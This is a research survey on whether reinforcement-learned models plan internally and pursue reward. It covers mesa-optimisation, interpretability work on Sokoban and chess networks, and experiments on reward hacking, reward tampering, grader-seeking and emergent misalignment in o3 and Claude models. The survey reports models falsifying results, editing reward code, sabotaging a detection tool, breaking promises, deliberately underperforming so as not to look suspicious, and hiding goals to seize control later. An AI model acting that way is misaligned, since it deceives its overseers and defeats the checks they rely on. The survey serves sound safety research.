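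Developers have disclosed little about how much of their computing power goes into RL. The clearest case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose training took 512 chips about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $200,000 to rent. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. The figure for InstructGPT's RL stage was about 1.6%.

RL's share of training computation has probably risen since then. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL computation from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These figures compare one model's RL computation with another's, so they don't measure RL's share of the total. But if a developer started from R1-Zero's 3.75% and increased RL tenfold with the same pretraining, RL would use 37.5% as much computation as pretraining. Another tenfold increase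 would bring it to 3.75 times as much. RL can't keep growing this quickly for long unless total computing budgets grow at the same rate.

### Progress since 2024

Broader measures show fast progress during the years in which RL expanded. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The figure had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer times with its tasks.

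The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-4 scored about 126, o1 about 142 and GPT-5 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. The index depends on which tests Epoch includes, and a gain of ten points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work.

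Neither measure can show how much of this acceleration came from RL rather than pretraining. Between one model and the next, a company may change the size of the network, its pretraining data, the RL, the tools available to the model and how long it reasons before answering. The turning point Epoch found also comes five months before o1's release. To isolate the effect of RL, someone would have to train a copy of a pretrained model with RL and compare it with the original under the same conditions. R1-Zero's results come close to this for mathematics and coding, but companies rarely publish such comparisons for their best models.

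R1-Zero and the scaling experiments are still enough to show that training on reward works at scale, at least for problems with checkable answers. Heavy use of RL also came much sooner than one participant in the 2024 thread had expected. But the method that has scaled is reward training of a pretrained policy. DeepSeek's attempt to add AlphaZero-style planning did not scale, so this case does not refute Turner's remark about direct optimisation, even though RL has become far more important than the light tuning he was writing about.

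## Networks that learned to plan without being built to

R1-Zero, OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 count as amortised because no outside program searches for their actions at run time. But a neural network performs a long computation of its own, which might include forming plans and choosing between them. If so, amortised training can produce a direct optimiser without anyone intending it, which weakens Millidge's reassurance that amortised systems stay close to their training data.

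### Mesa-optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this possibility mesa-optimisation. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training fits this definition because it searches for good network parameters. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

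You can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets the definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the person who designed it did all the searching.

The mesa-objective can also differ from the reward, so a planner inside a trained network may not be planning to get reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully navigate to the wrong place.

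Why would training produce a planner at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend and must prepare the network for N situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can tune the network for each situation, or it can build in an ability to do an amount x of optimisation at run time, at a training cost of f(x). The optimisation that each situation receives is

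(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that each unit of run-time search takes 10 units of training. Tuning alone divides P among the situations, so each gets 200 units if there are 5 situations and 10 units if there are 100. Putting everything into search gives each situation 100 units, however many there are, so search is better once there are more than 10. This crude model suggests that varied training, which Greenblatt described in the 2024 thread, favours planners.

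Other pressures make a network less likely to learn to plan. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may not reach a full search algorithm if half of one is no use. A penalty on run-time computation would also favour quick learned responses. Memory, however, helps a planner because the network can store partial results and continue from them.

In a postscript to his Conjecture essay, Millidge doubted that a network could search within a single pass, because search needs many repeated steps and a way to handle branches, and a fixed number of layers offers little of either. One reader objected that nobody knows what structure a direct optimiser needs, so we shouldn't be confident that a single pass rules one out.

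### A Sokoban player that forms plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban with a policy-gradient method and gave it no model of the game. The network has three layers with memory, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps its memory between moves.

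After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. An agent with a built-in module for simulating future steps solved 84%, and two networks whose structure imitated planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. Making the trained network wait for up to ten steps before moving helped it solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, much as a chess program improves with more time to search.

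Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of testing, while a tree search guided by a small version solved 94% but took 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, which left open what the network was computing. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They used probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction.

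The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then edited the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the next direction to take. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

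| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random edit | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random edit | 32% | 31% | 4% |

This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. It is less clear whether the network searches in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires scoring the options against an objective.

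Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separated these two claims. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once and compared their values. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search this way. The network sometimes walked in circles before a risky push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so. Each step slightly reduced its reward, so it had learned to give up some reward for more time to think.

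A later study explains much of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found groups of internal values that each stand for movement in one direction. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned connections extend each route one square at a time. They prefer to go straight on and turn mainly when something is in the way.
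3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, so that another route can take over.
4. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the others.

The connections in the second step contain part of a world model, since they represent how each move changes a position. The network learned this from reward alone. Wiping the stored values in the route channels reduced the solve rate by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the other channels.

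The Sokoban network has candidate routes, a partial world model and a way to choose. But it chooses by strength of activity, which nobody has shown to be an estimate of reward. Its goal also seems to be built into the connections that start routes at targets. If we gave AlphaZero's search a new scoring rule, it would play for the new goal at once. The Sokoban network has no obvious place to put such a rule, so although it does plan, its planning is probably limited to this kind of puzzle.

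### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a simple RL agent could play chess well only if it learned something like tree search internally. Leela Chess Zero's network is a partial test of this, since it plays well in a single pass with external search switched off. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Unlike the Sokoban network, it can't repeat its layers or take extra time.

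The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. To see the point of the knight move, a player normally has to notice the rook move that comes two turns later.

The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They ran the network on both versions and copied the values for one square from the altered run into the original run. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes that this is easier with the adapted network Jenner and colleagues used, which sees only the current position. Leela normally receives earlier positions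 too.

Most squares made little difference. Even the most influential of the ordinary squares had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to about 37%. For the square where the player's next piece would land, two turns later, the effect in the tenth layer was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%.

The researchers also found a connection that carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple probe could also identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

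This goes against a strong reading of Millidge's postscript, since the network looks ahead within a single pass. But the experiments only follow one good line of play, and they don't show the network comparing several lines by their expected results. They also used puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the others. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that the network's learned preferences among moves can override its look-ahead.

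Turner's test of switching off the search may therefore leave some planning in place, though we can't say how much of the network's strength depends on that planning.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one fragment at a time, but they can prepare for a rhyme before they reach the end of a line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line that ended in "grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its internal activity already represented possible endings such as "rabbit" and "habit".

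When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led naturally to that word, although the line no longer rhymed. The chosen ending therefore affected the words before it, which is planning in the ordinary sense.

The experiment gives no evidence of a search over an explicit objective. Several candidate words were active together, but a learned association with the rhyme could activate them without any step that scores the finished lines. The plan also covered only a few words. The finding still matters for Millidge's contrast between planners and generative models, because predicting human text can itself teach a model some planning. People plan their rhymes, so planning helps a model predict their poems.

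### The reply to Turner

Turner restricts his claim about reward to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Critics on LessWrong reply that the claim can fail even for these methods, because a policy gradient can train a network that learns on its own to pursue reward.

A game with two levers illustrates how a network can learn to plan without being built to. One lever gives 1 point 80% of the time, and the other does so 20% of the time. Before each pull, there is a 1% chance that the levers swap odds.

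If a developer trains a memoryless network while the left lever is better and then stops training, the network keeps pulling left even after the right lever becomes better, like the one-parameter policy described earlier. This behaviour fits Turner's description.

Now suppose the network has a memory, and its input includes its last choice and the points it received. The developer trains it with the same policy gradient over many games with swaps, then freezes it. The best strategy it could have learned works like this:

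1. The left lever has been paying well for a long time. Allowing for a swap just before this pull, the odds that left is now the worse lever are 1 to 99.
2. It pays nothing. A bad lever does this 80% of the time and a good one 20%, so the odds become four times as high, or 4 to 99.
3. After a second failure they are 16 to 99, and after a third, 64 to 99.
4. After a fourth they are 256 to 99, which means a 72% chance that left is the worse lever. The network switches to the right.

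(Another swap between these pulls would be possible, but including it doesn't change when the network switches.) The network's parameters didn't change during the game. The training method contained no model of the levers, but it could produce a network that tracks which lever is better and chooses whichever should give more reward.

Duan and colleagues used RL to train a network that they claimed was running its own RL algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues cited this work and considered such research the closest thing to mesa-optimisation that existed at the time.

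The reply is right that we can't infer what a trained network does from what its training algorithm does. But in this game the network might have learned a much simpler method than predicting reward. It could keep a counter that goes up by one after each failure and down by one after each success, never below zero, and change levers when the counter reaches four. Its behaviour would look almost the same as that of a network that predicts reward. In a more varied game a counter would not be enough, and an internal model would become a more likely explanation.

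The reward in the example is also part of the network's input, and the network pursues it only within one game. It has no reason to interfere with the levers or with its own training. R1-Zero received its reward only after finishing an answer, so it couldn't react to that reward while writing it. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the results is closer to the network in the example, because it can use the results to estimate its score before it finishes.

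Turner's account of the policy gradient therefore still holds, but it can't rule out that a policy trained this way will pursue reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model does.

### Is a chain of thought a plan?

Each fragment a reasoning model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the text serves as memory and the model can repeat a step as often as needed. Millidge thought a single pass lacked both memory and this ability to repeat steps. A network with 60 layers that writes 10,000 fragments can run up to 600,000 layers of computation in sequence.

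Suppose someone asks the model for a whole number above 2 that satisfies x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The model might try 2, find that it solves the equation but isn't above 2, then try 3 and stop. This counts as direct optimisation because it is a small search at run time with an explicit test. But the test comes from the user's question, and the model doesn't need to represent the reward from its training.

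Most requests don't come with a test like this, so when a model writes that an argument seems weak and tries another, it is relying on a learned judgement, somewhat as AlphaZero relies on its value estimate. But AlphaZero can always return to the best option it has found. A reasoning model usually follows one line of thought at a time and stops when it writes an answer, so it may abandon a good idea and never come back to it.

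The text could also look like planning without affecting the answer. To rule that out, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes, much as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban plans. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this when they inserted a few of an RL-trained model's choices into a small model's answers, which nearly doubled the small model's mathematics score. The result doesn't show whether those choices came from comparing plans, since a useful habit of checking would have a similar effect.

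R1-Zero's longer answers and more frequent checking are a closer parallel to the Sokoban network's walking in circles. In both cases, training rewarded only results, and the network learned to take more time before committing itself. Khatri and colleagues also found that longer reasoning raises the maximum performance RL can reach, which suggests that computation at run time is important.

To apply Turner's condition, we would need to know whether most of the optimisation happens in the reasoning. The natural test is to compare a trained model's answers with and without a chain of thought, as Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's play with and without search. Even a large drop in performance without the chain of thought would be hard to interpret, because reasoning also gives the model room for ordinary calculation, such as multiplying two long numbers, which takes many steps but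 isn't a search for the best action.

Chains of thought have one safety advantage over the plans inside the Sokoban and chess networks, because people can read them. Millidge suggested that a model might hide information in its text for later passes to use, so that the planning no longer appeared in the words, but he thought this would probably be difficult to learn in ordinary text generation. Training that rewards a model for the results of long reasoning increases the pressure to pass information forward, though not necessarily to hide it.

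## Tests of whether trained models seek reward itself

A network that has learned to plan could be planning for reward, for the task its developers set, or for something else that happened to earn reward in training. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Turner quotes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Bostrom wrote that RL systems tend towards wireheading as they become more intelligent, meaning that they take control of their own reward signal and neglect the task. According to Turner, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, also assumed in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that RL would produce systems that optimise reward. But he also argues in the same list that training an AI hard on a simple objective doesn't give it that objective as a goal.

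### Turner's argument of 2022

Turner answered both men in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He thought RL would probably not produce one, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a developer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is mostly processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens habits such as picking up rubbish when it comes into view.
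2. Training can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts only if the agent already has them and acts on them. Early in training, the robot has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls.
3. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour. By then it cares about tidying, and it can predict that pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.
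4. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that goes with it, such as seeking red things in a maze where every rewarded door is red.

Some RL methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replied that these theorems assume the agent tries every action. If the theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so no sensible developer would build one.

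He allowed that some people do care about pleasure for its own sake, and he expected intelligent RL agents to care somewhat about reward as a secondary matter. He also noted that training on many tasks might favour thinking about reward, because they all involve it. He said he hadn't yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model.

### The objection from selection

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, objected in the comments. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first strategy over time. Byrnes replied that real agents explore only a little, and might settle on the task as their goal while the task and the reward still matched. Christiano thought this would work only if they matched perfectly. Lukas Finnveden,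 another commenter, pointed out that they rarely do when people supply the ratings, because a system can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

The one-parameter policy described earlier helps to show what each side gets right. Let the two "actions" now be two strategies, doing the task and working out what will score well. If the network uses the second strategy with probability p, and it earns d more reward on average, the average update towards it is

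p × (1 − p) × d

Suppose the scoring strategy earns 0.05 more. When the network uses it half the time, the update is 0.0125. When the network uses it 1% of the time, the update is about 0.0005, 25 times smaller, and at one time in a million, there is practically no update. For training to strengthen the scoring strategy noticeably, there must therefore be both a gap between reward and task, as Christiano said, and some existing tendency to think about reward, as Turner said. A real network doesn't switch between two complete strategies, but the same two conditions matter.

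### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested what a trained agent pursues, using CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

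This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was not the one its developers intended. As with the red doors, the training reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

The result supports the fourth step of Turner's argument. The agent gave up reward to reach the place where reward used to be, which is the opposite of what a reward optimiser would do. But the result is no reason to think such agents are safe. The agent competently pursued an aim that nobody had chosen, and its training scores did not reveal this. If running right had been harmful, the agent's good record at collecting coins would not have prevented the harm.

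CoinRun is also an easy case for Turner's view because the network was small, was trained only on the game, and had no concept of reward that training could have turned into a goal.

### The premise Turner withdrew

Language models do have that concept. In December 2025 Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, withdrew one of his arguments for this reason. He had argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in RL, when a system would have no concept of reward. That fits a robot trained from scratch. But a language model learns about RL, reward hacking and fictional AIs from its pretraining text before it receives any reward, so it may already think about reward now and then (p in the formula above starts above zero), and training can strengthen those thoughts.

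Turner gave two more reasons for thinking reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and may act on it once they consider themselves clever AIs. A developer could also probably make a language model prioritise reward just by telling it to. He still didn't expect ordinary RL to produce a reward optimiser by itself.

### Specification gaming

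People often told Turner that language models had proved him wrong because they "reward hack" so much. He answered that researchers use this phrase for two things. In specification gaming, a system meets the letter of a task in a way its designers did not intend, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. In reward optimisation, it pursues reward as an end in itself. In a comment on a later experiment, Turner accepted that such models optimise for passing the tests, but said this was not what he had meant by optimising for reward.

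| Behaviour | Example | Is it reward optimisation in Turner's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware specification gaming | Driving a boat in circles because circling earned points in training | No |
| Deliberate specification gaming | Writing the expected test answers into a program | Not by itself |
| Following the grader | Choosing a coding style that the model thinks its grader prefers | Depends on the motive |
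| Reward tampering | Rewriting the code that calculates the reward | Usually |

The boundary between the task and the system that calculates the reward is not always clear. If a model has to make a program run faster and instead overwrites the timer so that it reads zero, we can describe the timer as part of either.

METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (June 2025) reported specification gaming by OpenAI's o3 in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. One possible reason is that models could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. When METR described this kind of cheating to o3 and asked whether it matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times.

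So o3 could distinguish a high score from what the user wanted, and it often pursued the score. This makes the boat example a poor comparison, but it doesn't show whether o3 sought the score for its own sake, because a model aiming only to make its program pass would have cheated in the same ways.

### A test of reward tampering

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the more extreme behaviour in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics, to changing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had not trained it to edit.

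Turner counts 8 trials out of about 33,000 in which the model changed its reward function. He takes this as support for his view, because the model almost never did so even though the reward function was plainly broken and the model had been pushed towards exploiting it.

The rate is low, about one trial in 4,100, but R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. At this rate, a run of that length would contain roughly 1,300 edits to the reward function. If these edits earned high rewards and developers failed to notice them, training would reinforce them. The experiment measured how often the behaviour first appears, which is only the starting value of p. It also tested only for tampering, and a model that wanted reward could decide that doing the task was the surest way to get it.

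### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

The next Anthropic experiment suggested that specification gaming can be dangerous whether or not the model seeks reward itself. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, selected because they knew a model could exploit them. One trick was to make the program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

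As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests. When the researchers asked it about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time. RLHF on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

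The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that made cheating acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Among the example instructions in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the most permissive asks the model to hack "whenever you get the opportunity" to help test the training tasks, and the harshest says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack so blatantly.

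This is good evidence for part of Turner's account. The reward and the cheating were nearly the same in both versions, but the resulting models were very different, so the reward alone didn't determine the model's goals. The difference came from how the model interpreted its own cheating. The result is also a reason not to treat his argument as reassuring, because the model became broadly worse without any sign that it needed to have reward as a goal.

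Inoculation may not remove the problem completely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation still led to undesirable behaviour in other settings.

### Turner's two predictions

Turner's post of December 2025 also turned his view into two predictions with public criteria. The first comes true if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication describes an RL-trained system that meets all of these conditions:

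1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
2. It learned this from standard RL, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by editing the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

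The second prediction requires all of this and at least one of three further results. The same behaviour could appear in a model that had never read about AI, it could persist after researchers remove the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or a credible analysis could trace it to RL alone. Turner predicted that neither event would happen.

Neither question appears to have resolved by October 2026. The third condition makes the first question quite strict, since a model could base every decision on what its grader would score highly and never touch the reward signal. Turner could therefore be right on both predictions even if reward-seeking is common.

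### Models that reason about their graders

Turner wrote in December 2025 that nobody knew how to reliably test why an AI takes an action. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, have since made some progress in two studies. Both studies used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during RL for capabilities, before any safety training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examine the models' chains of thought for what they call metagaming. This is reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the situation described in the prompt, such as hidden tests or a monitor. In one example, a model answering a survey about power-seeking wrote that it had to choose its answers "to maximize final reward".

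During RL, metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In alignment tests, the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

OpenAI's figures for three of the tests show that safety training had mixed effects. In the first, the model faces an impossible programming task and may falsely claim success. In the second, it can falsify records to avoid a penalty. In the third, it learns that a high score will prevent its deployment, so it has a reason to do badly on purpose.

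| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The improvement in the second test could mean that o3 learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They found that metagaming was rare in ordinary use, appearing in only about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

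They also found no sign of the wider misbehaviour Anthropic had reported, even on some of the same tests. Successful reward hacking had been rare during this part of o3's training, so a model can learn to think a great deal about its grader without learning to cheat.

A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes whether the published transcripts contain metagaming. Turner had made the related point in 2025 that a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be speaking loosely about doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) deals with part of this problem by having a second model read the reasoning. In its test, a user claims to be one of the model's graders, and the second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions this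 claim, uses it as a reason to answer, or suspects a trick.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The second study, by Højmark and colleagues, tests whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour, as they would expect if the model acts on what the grader rewards. This avoids relying on what the model writes. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

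Their first attempts failed in an instructive way. After learning that one authority liked a certain coding style, a model would often assume that everyone else liked it too. If it then used that style, it might have been trying to please its users. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other:

1. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B.
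2. They trained another copy to believe the reverse.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used style A.

If the first copy uses style A more often, the model is favouring the grader. The researchers also ran versions that replaced users or the grader with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. To check the method, they built three models to favour the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the model built to favour users put them above the grader.

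They then tested four versions of o3 from different points in its RL training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Behaviour changed much less in comparisons that didn't involve the grader. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every comparison.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a program, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

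| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version broke its promise almost as often before reading any of the documents as it did when it believed this, so the 9% is the more striking figure. The late version could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying records, gave a similar result.

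Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL until they cheated by editing their test files. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. There was nothing about editing tests in the invented documents, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something more general than one way to cheat.

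This is the strongest evidence so far that RL can make a model aim to satisfy its grader. But the o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions that OpenAI never released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

The study also doesn't meet Turner's criteria. In the promise test, the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did have to choose between the reward and the task, and the late version broke its promise to finish the program only 9% of the time. But the documents may also have made it think more about honesty in general, and the test didn't measure whether it would try to influence the reward signal itself. The researchers also use "reward-seeking" more broadly than Turner does, to include trying to satisfy a monitor after training has ended and wanting approval only as a means to another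 goal.

A simpler test comes closer to Turner's choice. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a task in which the user asks for, say, an even number, while a hint in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards odd ones. A late version of o3 followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model. It did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. Telling the model that people would review its reasoning reduced the behaviour but didn't end it, and the model sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. When it followed the hint, the model put reward ahead of the user's request, but this was a single artificial setting, and the model still did not try to change the reward signal.

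Højmark and colleagues summarise related findings that Anthropic has reported about its own models. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That comes close to deceiving the process that assigns the score, but it is one episode, and Turner asks for it in more than 70% of cases. When researchers steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Some of its reward therefore depended on that representation, whether or not the model mentioned the grader in writing.

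### Does it matter whether a model wants reward?

One could object that this dispute has little to do with safety. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal without seeking reward. A reader of *Physics of RL* gives a more worrying example, in which developers train an AI to promote dumbbells and it learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached. If it is clever enough, it may hide this preference until it can act on it freely, without ever thinking about reward. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, and a company in that position would not care much whether the agents valued their score for its own sake.

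This is right about the size of the danger, but the motive affects which safeguards work. Developers can correct a CoinRun agent by moving the coin in some of the training levels, because an agent that runs to the end will then earn less than one that looks for the coin. The same remedy may fail with a competent reward-seeker, which will work out what each new task rewards and do it. Its score will match that of a model with good intentions, so training will not favour the well-intentioned model.

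Tests of good behaviour have the same weakness. A reward-seeker will behave well in a test if it thinks the test rewards good behaviour, and nobody knows what it will do when there is no grader. Making the grader accurate and hard to fool matters more when a model seeks reward, but even a perfect grader would do little about a model that behaves well only to gain power later.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues for a wider category than reward-seeking, covering AIs that want to do well in training and evaluation in some sense. Seeking reward on the current task is one version of this. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes fitness-seekers as safer in many ways than schemers, but still a serious concern. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says they might be safer because what they want is probably limited in time and resources,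 and because they are likely to behave in deployment much as they did in training, while a schemer is looking for a chance to take control.

A fitness-seeker should also be easier to catch than a schemer. Developers can test for one that wants a high score now by offering it a tempting way to cheat, which a schemer would refuse in order to keep their trust. One commenter on the odd-and-even test applied this reasoning to o3, arguing that only a model close to a simple reward-seeker would take such an obvious chance to cheat.

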